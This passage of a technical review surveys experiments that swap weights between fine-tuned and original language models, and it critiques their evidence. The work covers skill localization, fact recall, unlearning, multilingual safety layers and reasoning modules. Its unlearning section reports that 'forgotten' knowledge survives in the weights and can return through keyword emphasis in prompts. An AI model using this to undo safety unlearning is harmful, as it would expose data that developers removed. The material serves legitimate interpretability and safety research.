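| SmolVLA, objects | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.061 |
| π0.5, spatial | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| π0.5, objects | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Without the middle column, the replacement encoder seems worse than the original in SmolVLA and better in π0.5. When both encoders use the same connector, the replacement is better in SmolVLA and worse in π0.5. The new connector alone raised SmolVLA's error by about half and cut π0.5's by about half, and both changes were larger than the difference between the encoders.

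Zeng and She also trained a small adapter inside the replacement encoder. On SmolVLA's spatial tasks, this lowered the error from 0.068 to 0.053, about the same as in the original system. The replacement's higher error therefore probably came more from a poor fit with the rest of the system than from missing knowledge, although the adapter could also have learned something new from the robot data. Much of the score didn't depend on the encoder. With a black image in place of the camera's view, SmolVLA's error was only 13% to 25% higher than with the replacement encoder.

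A drop in performance is easier to attribute to lost knowledge when both encoders come from the same training run. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, which researchers fine-tuned to recognise birds. On a separate test of bird recognition, accuracy fell from 17.6% at epoch 20 to 14.5% at epoch 60. Swapping encoders between these two checkpoints showed that the later image encoder accounted for 2.53 percentage points of the loss and the later text encoder for 0.66, with almost no interaction between the two. Badly matched encoders should have made the mixed pairs less accurate than these separate effects predict. Most of the loss therefore seems to lie in the image encoder, though the result comes from a single run.

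## Moving fine-tuned weights into the original model

Fine-tuning mostly preserves the arrangement of a model's weights, so researchers can swap parts much smaller than a whole encoder, even single weights, between a fine-tuned model and its original without a stitching layer. They call this grafting, with the fine-tuned model as the donor and the original as the recipient. They aim to find a small set of fine-tuned weights that gives the original model the new skill.

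### Choosing single weights with a mask

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, describe a graft with a mask γ, a list with one entry for each weight. Where the entry is 1, the hybrid takes the fine-tuned value, and where it is 0, it keeps the original value:

θ_graft = γ · θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) · θ_original

Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights from 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 to 0.52, −0.05 and 0.09. With the mask (0, 1, 0), the hybrid has weights 0.50, −0.05 and 0.10.

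No one can try every mask on a model with tens of millions of weights, so Panigrahi and colleagues searched for a good one. They started with the 0.001% of weights that had changed most in fine-tuning. They then let each mask entry vary between 0 and 1 and adjusted the entries for 100 steps to reduce the hybrid's errors on the task, without training the weights any further. The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500.

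The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT, fine-tuned on one task at a time with 4,096 examples per class. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Graft of at most 0.01% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| News topics | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 88.0 | 84.7 |
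| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Average of six single-sentence tasks | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Average of six two-sentence tasks | 84.3 | 80.9 |

Every graft in this setting kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. With only 64 examples per class, three tasks fell slightly short of that. A share of the raw score also makes a graft look better than a recovery score does. The QNLI graft kept 96% of the accuracy, but if the original model did no better than guessing (50%), the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained by fine-tuning. That gives a recovery score of 0.91, which is still a large effect for so few weights.

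The skill was sparse, meaning that few weights were enough, but the selected weights were spread over many modules. For most tasks they were concentrated in the middle layers, and they belonged mainly to the value matrices of attention, the first feed-forward matrix and the normalization steps.

### Whether the mask shows where training put the skill

Very small learned masks worked much better than masks of the same size that selected the most-changed weights or random weights. This fits the earlier finding that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. However, only the learned masks had been fitted to the task, and using labelled examples to select 8,500 of about 85 million weights is itself a kind of training. The search could assemble a working classifier from changes that do something else in the fine-tuned model.

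There is some evidence against this. On film reviews, the graft and the fine-tuned model gave the same answer 95.3% of the time. Given their accuracies, they would have agreed only about 86% of the time if their errors were unrelated. But some reviews are hard for any classifier, so even two independently trained models would make some of the same mistakes. A better control would be to run the search on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task. If it still found a mask that classified film reviews well, the search would be supplying much of the skill.

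Panigrahi and colleagues also reset the masked weights to their original values and trained only those weights. Accuracy on QNLI reached 87.4%, higher than the graft's 84.7%. Training only the biases, the constants that a network adds after multiplying by a matrix, gave 87.8% on the same task, yet grafting the biases from a normally fine-tuned model worked poorly. Parameters can therefore learn a task when trained alone even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put the skill in them, so the 87.4% result doesn't confirm that the skill belongs in the masked weights.

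The result also depended on the training algorithm. Most of the experiments used stochastic gradient descent, the simplest method of adjusting weights. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, they found no sparse graft that performed well. Adding a penalty on the total change in the weights made sparse grafts work again. How a model is trained can affect whether a skill is concentrated in a few weights or spread across many, so a mask describes one training run rather than the task in general.

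Grafts were also more accurate on unfamiliar data. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the full model scored 62.1% on SNLI, a related task with pairs of statements, while the graft scored 80.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues infer that the graft captures the core of the skill and leaves out quirks of the training data. But in a similar comparison, moving all the weights part of the way back towards their original values, with no mask, scored 79.6%, against 80.0% for grafting. Much of the benefit may come simply from staying close to the original model.

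The best evidence that tasks occupy separate locations comes from a model fine-tuned on eight datasets at once. Panigrahi and colleagues searched for one mask per dataset and found that the masks hardly overlapped. Each graft improved its own task and a few similar ones, but not the rest. Grafting the combined masks of a group of tasks gave about 70% of the full model's gains on that group. All these grafts used the same fine-tuned weights, so their different effects must come from which weights they included. The masks could still exaggerate how separate the tasks are in the model, because the researchers chose each mask only to improve its own task, without trying to include weights that served the others.

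### Swapping weights at individual words

A fixed mask applies to every word the model reads. A fact may come into play only at certain words, such as a person's name, and a fixed mask can't show this. Nor does a successful graft show that the selected weights are necessary. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, another version of the *Dynamic Weight Grafting* paper, address both problems by giving the mask a separate setting for each token. For component c at token t:

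θ_c(t) = θ_c,fine-tuned if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c,original if γ_c(t) = 0

The program runs the model one token at a time and changes the weights between tokens. It stores the keys and values that attention computes at each token, so the model can still use those produced by the fine-tuned weights when it processes later tokens with the original weights.

The film experiment described earlier used this method on four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Pythia, Gemma 1.1 and GPT-2 XL. The models were trained on about 10,000 short articles, questions and answers about 1,000 invented films with real actors. A typical test sentence was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", which the model had to complete with the right co-star. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely next tokens, because a sensible continuation might also begin with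 "the" or the film's title.

If the fine-tuned weights run only at "Brad Pitt", the original weights have to produce the co-star from what the fine-tuned weights stored at the name. Nief and colleagues call this enrichment. If the fine-tuned weights run only at "with", they have to produce the co-star from the original weights' representation of Brad Pitt, which Nief and colleagues call recall.

| Where the fine-tuned weights run | Result |
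|---|---|
| First name and last token | Full or nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| First name only | Enough for some examples (28% in GPT-2 XL) |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Everywhere except the first name and last token | Near zero in all four models |
| Everywhere except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the first name | Better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |

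GPT-2 XL is the exception because it could often name the co-star without fine-tuned weights at the last token, although they helped. Nief and colleagues suggest that the model also retrieves the fact at tokens between the name and the end of the sentence, then passes it on. They add that its 48 layers, more than the other three models have, might give it more chances to do this. They did not test either idea.

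The near-zero result could also occur without any loss of knowledge. Nief and colleagues observed that hybrids sometimes become uncertain and predict common words instead. A hybrid with original weights at the last token might encode the right name but fail to predict that a name comes next. Swapping in weights trained on the form of the sentence, but not the fact, would help distinguish these explanations.

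The pattern was similar when the researchers invented the actors too, and when they gave real films the wrong casts, so the new facts had to replace old ones. It also held for a question ending in "An actor named", so the effect at the last token doesn't depend on a word such as "with". Gentler fine-tuning made the first name alone and the last token alone less effective, so the effect of a single position depends partly on how hard the researchers trained the model.

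### Separating the facts from the form of the task

During fine-tuning, these models learned both the casts and how sentences about casts usually continue. Grafting weights from a fine-tuned model into the original transfers both. To isolate the facts, Nief and colleagues needed a recipient model that had already learned the form of the task.

The researchers used the "reversal curse" to make the recipient model. A language model that learns "Tom Cruise stars with Josh Hartnett" often can't complete "Josh Hartnett stars with". The researchers trained the recipient on each pair of actors in one order only and the donor on both orders, then tested the order that only the donor had been trained on. The recipient had learned the names and the type of sentence, so it mainly lacked the fact in the tested direction.

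This recipient made it possible to replace single components at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the feed-forward blocks with only the output matrices of attention worked nearly as well as grafting them with all of attention. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Good results also required both matrices of the feed-forward block.

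The feed-forward block reads what the output matrix writes, and Nief and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes the output matrices so that they trigger the right response in the late feed-forward blocks. This would explain why the two work so much better together. The blocks could not supply the new fact reliably without a matching change in attention, so "feed-forward blocks store facts" is too simple a description of what these models learned. The masks of Panigrahi and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. They favoured value matrices, which, like output matrices, affect what information attention moves rather than which positions it attends to.

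Another experiment combined parts of three models: the original, a "task model" fine-tuned on the same kind of sentence but with other actors and films, and a model fine-tuned on the tested facts. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid used the task model's attention but took its output matrices and feed-forward blocks from the model fine-tuned on the tested facts. When the hybrid also used the task model's attention at the first name, accuracy reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Using the task model's feed-forward blocks at the name instead of its attention gave no clear gain over changing the last token alone.

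The task model had never seen the tested facts, so its attention weights could not have supplied them at the name. They must have helped in some more general way, perhaps by preparing the name for later retrieval. In the simpler experiment, a graft at the name could therefore succeed partly because of these general changes, and only the three-way comparison shows this. Nief and colleagues focus on Gemma and Llama in these component tests because recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

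### Restoring an "unlearned" model

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as private information or the text of a copyrighted book. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) moved parts of the original model (the donor) back into the unlearned one to test whether this fine-tuning removes the knowledge.

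They used two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, two unlearning methods, and ten well-known concepts per model, of the same kind as "Harry Potter". They wrote the output of a feed-forward block as

output = m · W_V, where m = f(W_K · x)

In the memory-lookup view of the block, the first matrix, W_K, maps an input x to coefficients m, which determine how strongly the block adds each vector stored in the second matrix, W_V. If unlearning erases knowledge from these stored vectors, restoring the original W_V should bring it back.

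Hong and colleagues scored each restoration by how much closer it brought the model's next-token scores to those of the original model:

score = 1 − (restored model's squared distance from the original) / (unlearned model's squared distance from the original)

A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means a perfect match. They restored five neighbouring layers at a time.

| What they restored | Type | Score |
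|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrices | Weights | Below 0.001 in every layer |
| Attention outputs | Activations | Above 0.3 from layer 15, above 0.4 from layer 27 |
| Feed-forward coefficients in the last two or three layers | Activations | 0.8 or higher |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Activations | Above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the weights did almost nothing, while restoring activations brought back most of the original behaviour. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored vectors nearly intact and changed how the model retrieves them. The claim that the vectors were nearly intact is well supported for changes confined to five neighbouring layers, since swapping the original vectors back in made almost no difference. Restoring the second matrix in every layer at once would test whether small changes across layers add up.

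The activation results are weaker evidence about where the knowledge is. Hong and colleagues recorded the coefficients while the intact model was answering the same question, so the coefficients in the last layers may already contain most of the answer. Copying them could produce the right output even if the unlearned model had lost the knowledge. Restoring the weights that compute the coefficients would be a fairer test, because the unlearned model would have to retrieve the answer itself.

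The side effects of unlearning fit the idea that it changes retrieval. In tests of four methods, the more a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed too. Stronger support comes from *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a later study that inserted nothing into the model. The study measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the answer before and after unlearning, and found that emphasizing keywords in the prompt could often bring the "forgotten" knowledge back. When this failed, unlearning tended to have damaged the model's general abilities. A recorded activation might contain the answer, but a keyword doesn't, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned weights.

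### Choosing modules by their activations

Training can also weaken abilities that developers want to keep. Several studies from 2026 try to restore these abilities with transplants, and two of the studies choose which weights to move by comparing activations.

*Beyond Learning* runs two models on the same mathematics problems and measures the average size of each module's output, where a module is a single weight matrix. It then copies the 8 to 128 matrices whose outputs differ most from one model into the other, with no further training. The paper tests this on Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and on Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. In each setting, the better-performing model is the donor.

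The paper reports recovery scores of up to 300%, but the test had only 50 questions. The table gives the number of correct answers, with the best hybrid in each setting.

| Models and length limit for answers | Recipient | Donor | Best hybrid | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, 32 tokens | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% |
| Phi, 128 tokens | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi, 512 tokens | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
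| Gemma, 128 tokens | 3 | 11 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemma, 512 tokens | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% |

The 300% gain means that the hybrid answered four questions correctly and the donor answered one. The paper picked the best number of matrices after seeing the results on these questions, which favours hybrids that scored well by chance. A limit of 32 tokens leaves little room to work out a problem, so a model can score higher just by answering more briefly.

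Which matrices were selected depended more on the pair of models than on mathematics. Although the task was the same, seven of the eight matrices that differed most between the Phi models were in feed-forward blocks, while all eight for the Gemma models were in attention blocks. Showing that the selected matrices hold a mathematical skill would require comparing them with equal numbers of randomly chosen matrices, on questions that weren't used in the selection.

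In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) work at a finer scale, comparing individual channels. A channel is one number in a module's output and corresponds to one row of a weight matrix. The recipient was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is strong in mathematics but weak in other subjects, and the donor was the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wanted to restore science in nine languages without losing mathematics in English and Chinese. The fine-tuning in the table used 1,500 examples per ability.

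| Model | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| Donor | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Selected channels transplanted | 87.4 | 16.0 |
| Best of three other merging methods on science | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| Recipient, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Selected channels transplanted, then fine-tuned | 85.0 | 19.2 |

The transplant moved 4.73% of the weights and closed 28% of the gap in science. Fine-tuning alone closed 33%, and the two together closed 52%. The transplanted weights evidently gave the model a better starting point for fine-tuning.

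It is doubtful that the transplanted weights carried scientific knowledge. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The donor did no better than that, and the recipient did much worse, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The transplant may have restored some ability to respond properly in languages such as Arabic or Thai without adding any scientific knowledge.

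The overlap between channel sets is further evidence that the selection mostly reflects the language of the text rather than the subject. Jin and colleagues selected the top 1% of channels for each combination of language and subject. The sets for mathematics and science shared 68% of their channels in English and 81% in Arabic, whereas the English and Arabic sets for mathematics shared only 25%. The paper nevertheless describes the sets as well separated.

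The selected channels also overlapped by only 4% to 6% with the channels whose weights had changed most, compared with 1% by chance. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that activations reveal important weights that training had not changed much. The low overlap could also mean that many of the selected channels differ between the models only because they receive different input from earlier layers, in which case copying their weights would transfer little. A later section discusses Sun and colleagues' comparison of weights with activations, which addresses this problem directly.

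### Layer swaps for multilingual safety

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) transplanted the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, and another copy on 2,000 English safety examples. They then replaced some layers of each language-specific model with layers from the safety model.

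Their method chooses layers by how much the weights changed in training. For each model, it measures the size of each layer's change relative to the original weights, then expresses this as a share of the total over all layers. It copies the layer from either the safety model or the language model, whichever has the clearly larger share, and averages the two versions if neither does. A variant makes the same choice separately for attention and feed-forward blocks.

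The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model, Qwen3Guard.

| Language | Original | Language model | Safety model | Fixed layer swap | Layers chosen by weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
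| Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
| Average | 32.6 | 37.8 | 16.0 | 21.2 | 18.7 |

On average, the layers chosen by weight change closed 88% of the gap between the language models and the safety model. The percentages depend heavily on the judge, though. A second judge, based on Gemma, rated 58.5% of the Swahili model's answers unsafe, compared with 17.8% for the first judge. Qwen3Guard agreed with human raters on all 50 Korean prompts but on only 70% of the 50 Swahili prompts.

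With Qwen3 8B as the base model, the average unsafe rate was 22.2% originally, 32.3% after language training and 21.5% in the hybrids. The hybrids' improvement over the language-trained model may not come from the transplanted safety training, since undoing the harm from the language training would lower the rate almost as much. Putting the original model's layers in the same places would test this. But in Llama, the hybrids were much safer than the original model, so the safety layers clearly contributed.

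Shin and Hwang found that safety training changed the middle layers relatively more, while language training changed the bottom and top layers more. They infer that safety emerges in the middle layers, though the pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili. This is weak evidence of where safety is located, because it is based on how much the weights changed.

Their test of different layer boundaries is more informative. In these Bengali hybrids, the lowest and highest layers came from the language model, and the layers between them came from the safety model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

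| Lowest layers from the language model | Top 2 layers also from the language model | Top 4 | Top 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The hybrid that took its 6 lowest and 6 highest layers from the language model had an unsafe rate of 20.6%, compared with 28.9% for the hybrid that took its 10 lowest and 2 highest. Both had the same number of safety layers and differed only in layers 7 to 10 and 27 to 30 of the model's 32, so safety weights seem to matter more in layers 7 to 10 than in layers 27 to 30. Damage from the language-trained layers is a less likely explanation, because language training hardly changed the overall unsafe rate in Bengali. The safest of these hybrids had an unsafe rate of 17.8%, considerably lower than the 24.8% of the hybrid selected by the weight-change rule, so the rule did not identify the layers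 that mattered most.

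## Whether reasoning sits in one module

The masks and swaps in the last section identified different weights for each task or pair of models. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, claim more generally that one type of module is chiefly responsible for reasoning in any language model that reasons well. This module is the attention output matrix, which maps the attention heads' outputs into the residual stream.

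Reasoning here means working through a hard problem in writing before giving an answer. The main donors are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning ordinary models on solutions written by its much larger model R1. The ordinary models are public, so the one each donor was made from can serve as its recipient.

### How much each matrix changed

Shao and Wu first measured how much each type of matrix differed between ancestor and donor, in models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The output matrix changed the most at every size except the smallest, where it came second. At 14 and 32 billion parameters it changed at least twice as much as any other matrix. They also divided each weight's change by its original value. These ratios formed two peaks in the output matrix and a single peak around zero in the other matrices.

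The pattern is consistent, but in several earlier experiments the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that some layers may change more than others because the training signal is stronger there. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined the direction of the changes in Olmo-3-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The attention output matrix did not stand out by this measure, because on real inputs the changes to it and to the last feed-forward matrix both acted along very few directions (effectively 1.56 and 1.62, respectively).

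### Six problems instead of two

Shao and Wu based a guess on the weight changes and tested it by swapping modules. For each hybrid, they replaced one type of module in every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same type from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They then tested the hybrids, without further training, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

| Taken from the donor | Score (%) | Problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
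|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (recipient) | 6.7 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output matrices | 20.0 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 0 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Everything (donor) | 23.3 | 7 | 11,892 |

The output matrices have a recovery score of 4/5, or 0.8, but this is based on a difference of four problems. In the pattern most favourable to the claim, the hybrid solved both problems that the recipient solved and four more. If the swap had no effect, either model would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, and the same model would solve all four in one comparison out of eight.

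Repeated runs give a better idea of the noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran both original models on AIME 2024 ten times. The recipient averaged 11.3%, or 3.4 problems (standard deviation 3.6 points), and the donor averaged 28.7%, or 8.6 problems (standard deviation 4.8 points). Measured against these averages, the hybrid gained 2.6 problems out of a possible 5.2, so its recovery score falls to 0.5. If the hybrid's score varies as much as the donor's, a 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to 5.5 problems, which includes both no effect and the whole gap.

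The two studies used different prompts and length limits, so this is only a rough check. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 base models improved by about 60% without the usual chat template. Shao and Wu noticed that a chat format often produced nonsense in their swap experiments, so they used plain text. Some of the hybrid's gain could therefore come from responding better to the prompt.

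Shao and Wu stress that the hybrid solved problems that the recipient could not, but one failed attempt is weak evidence that the recipient could not solve a problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), the unmodified recipient solved an average of 8.45% of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, but solved 72.65% at least once in 1,024 attempts. Many of those successes may be luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. Still, a swap can turn a failure into a success by making a solution more likely, without adding an ability.

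The two scores of zero are also weak evidence against the other modules. The hybrid with the donor's feed-forward blocks repeated the same few words at great length. A model that does this would fail even if those blocks held everything the donor had learned about reasoning. The hybrid with the donor's query, key and value matrices still wrote sensible sentences, but it solved only two fewer problems than the recipient.

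### Larger models

At 7 billion parameters, swapping the output matrices brought no notable gain on hard problems, though it still made the answers longer and did not lower accuracy. Shao and Wu attribute the lack of gain to the normalization weights, which differ more between recipient and donor in larger models. When they transplanted those weights too, the hybrid still failed to reason. They suspect that the donor's normalization did not suit the recipient's remaining weights.

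A mismatch of this kind is plausible, but it could equally explain why the feed-forward swap failed at 1.5 billion parameters. Shao and Wu accept that failure as evidence but attribute the other to a mismatch. Given the longer answers, the output matrices may instead mainly transfer the donor's tendency to write more, which might help a small model with a few problems and do little for a larger one.

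Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, swapped the output matrix alone between Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version, one layer at a time. They scored the hybrids on GSM8K, a large set of school-level word problems. Putting the distilled model's matrix into the original model raised scores slightly in the middle layers. The reverse swap lowered scores by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and by little in the later ones. The output matrix therefore matters in a larger model, but they did not swap the other matrices in the same way, so their results can't show that the output matrix matters most.

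They also swapped layers cumulatively. Returning the first few layers of the distilled model to their original state lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. They don't make clear whether they swapped whole layers or only the output matrices, and the result would support Shao and Wu only if the swaps were limited to the output matrices.

### Training only the output matrix

The swap failed in larger models, so Shao and Wu turned to selective training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, updating only certain parts of the model. Every run updated the normalization weights, as well as the embeddings and final prediction layer, without which training failed. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

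| Other parts trained | Weights trained (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| None | 1.5 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Output matrices | 3.2 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| All attention matrices | 5.6 | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

On AIME, training the output matrices matched full training, at 11 problems solved each. On the other two tests, which have many more questions, training the output matrices closed 77% and 33% of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. In a 14-billion-parameter model, it again matched full training on AIME and closed 61% and 44% of the gap on the other tests. This is impressive for a tenth of the weights, but it misses part of what full training adds, especially in science.

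Shao and Wu also report that the training loss showed signs of overfitting when they trained the whole model, and infer that the model with trained output matrices learned to reason instead of memorizing. The test scores don't support this inference, because the fully trained model did at least as well on all three tests.

A more basic problem is that selective training shows what a module *can* learn, which may differ from what it learns when the whole model is trained. Suppose a model's answer depends on the sum of two weights, a + b, and the sum must rise by 2. Ordinary training raises each weight by 1. Training only a raises a by 2 and solves the task completely, and training only b works equally well. Someone who tried only a might conclude that the skill is in a. But transplanting a from the normally trained model into the untrained one raises the sum by only 1.

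Panigrahi and colleagues' bias experiment showed the same thing in a real network. One could test the claim at 32 billion parameters by transplanting the output matrices of the *fully* trained model into the original model, but Shao and Wu do not report this swap.

They also did not train the feed-forward blocks alone, so those blocks can't be compared with the output matrix. Other studies, which did not train for reasoning, suggest that the feed-forward blocks would have done well. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), training only the feed-forward matrices on new tasks came within one point of training all modules, on average. Training only the query, key and value matrices did far worse, scoring 44.87% on an easy science test compared with 93.69% for all modules. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that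 adjusting a single feed-forward matrix per layer was enough for safety training.

### Disabling modules

In their last test, Shao and Wu disabled one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of a 64-layer model by setting its weights to zero or replacing them with random numbers. They then judged whether the model could still hold a conversation.

| Disabled matrix | Set to zero | Random weights |
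|---|---|---|
| Query or key | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| Value | Sensible reply | Fluent but off the subject |
| Output | Sensible reply | Sensible reply |
| Any feed-forward matrix | Nonsense | Nonsense |

Shao and Wu conjecture that the output matrix handles reasoning and the other modules handle conversation. The ratings in the table come from a single conversation, although they saw similar patterns in others. More importantly, they did not test whether the damaged models could still reason, so the finding that models can converse without the output matrix does not show that reasoning depends on it.

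The results for attention also conflict with the proposed division. When the output matrix is zero, attention adds nothing to the residual stream, so the query and key matrices in those layers have no effect either. The model still replied sensibly, so it did not need them for conversation. Setting the query or key matrix to zero produced nonsense because attention still ran but added an even mixture of all tokens to the stream, which gave later layers bad input.

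Shao and Wu acknowledge that they tested few model families and that some of their evidence is qualitative. Their results make it likely that the output matrix contributes to reasoning. But Nief and colleagues found that it also contributes to recalling facts, so even a solid contribution to reasoning would not make it a module specifically for reasoning.

### Weights with small gradients

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, give a different answer. They place reasoning in weights with small gradients, whatever module those weights belong to. A weight's gradient measures how much the model's error changes when that weight changes slightly. If L(x) is the error on example x, the score of weight w is

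I(w) = average over x of |∂L(x)/∂w|

They computed these scores on 100 reasoning examples. They then took the weight differences between a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-7B and added them to Qwen2.5-7B only at either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring weights. With the lowest-scoring 10%, the hybrid reached 83.18% on GSM8K, compared with 87.23% for the reasoning model. With a smaller share of the lowest-scoring weights, it reached 70.79%. Adding the differences at the highest-scoring weights made performance collapse.

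Whether the first two scores show any transfer depends on how well the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B does, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss. Two versions tuned without R1-style training give a rough baseline. The safety-tuned one scored 69.42% on GSM8K and the medical one 69.40%, so the hybrid that scored 70.79% may have gained almost nothing.

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide the unmodified model's scores on other tests. Yang and colleagues built the hybrid in the table with their full method, which adds 5% of the weights for reasoning and 5% for safety.

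| Test | Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Safety-tuned model | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 86.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Measured from the unmodified model's scores, the hybrid closed 22% of the gap on MATH-500 and 53% on AIME, where it solved ten problems instead of one. The two teams used different test settings, but a gain of nine problems is unlikely to be due to chance. On MATH-500, however, the hybrid did worse than the safety-tuned model. The method seems to transfer something useful for hard problems, though less than the GSM8K scores suggest.

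It is unclear whether small gradients mark where reasoning is. By definition, small changes to these weights make little difference, so a hybrid that changes only them will probably keep most of the original model's abilities. Changing a tenth of the most sensitive weights, without the others they work with, is likely to break the model. In one such test, which did not select reasoning weights, GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.15%. Models with no reasoning transplant score about 69%, so the drop reflects damage rather than a lack of reasoning weights. Adding the changes at randomly chosen weights would show whether small gradients help find reasoning or only help avoid damage.

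Yang and colleagues also observe that reasoning models have smaller gradients overall than ordinary ones. A model that already predicts a text well tends to have small gradients throughout, so this does not show where reasoning is located either. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, the reasoning version of the 7B model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B, so the transplanted difference includes extra training in mathematics as well as training in reasoning. Yang and colleagues report the same contrast between low and high gradients in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the reasoning versions do come from the models they are compared with.

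### Middle and late layers in visual reasoning

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives a third answer, concluding that in models that reason about images, reinforcement learning improves reasoning by refining the middle and late layers. Its "Frankenstein-style" analysis compared each model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after additional reinforcement learning, for three published training recipes.

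Researchers first located abilities in the 28-layer model from which the others were trained. To find where it uses visual information, they ran it on two images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped the image tokens at one layer. Early layers mattered for recognising objects, and early and middle layers mattered for reading text and counting. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time on text-only mathematics problems and found that the late layers mattered most. Reinforcement learning changed the weights most in the middle layers. In the middle and late layers, its changes lay along fewer directions than those from supervised training.

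Li and colleagues then divided the layers into three roughly equal groups and transplanted every combination of groups from the model trained with reinforcement learning into the fine-tuned one. The table shows the change in MATH-500 score, in points.

| Layers transplanted | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| Early | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| Middle | +2 | −4 | +5 |
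| Late | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and middle | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| Early and late | −5 | +12 | +7 |
| Middle and late | +3 | +1 | +4 |
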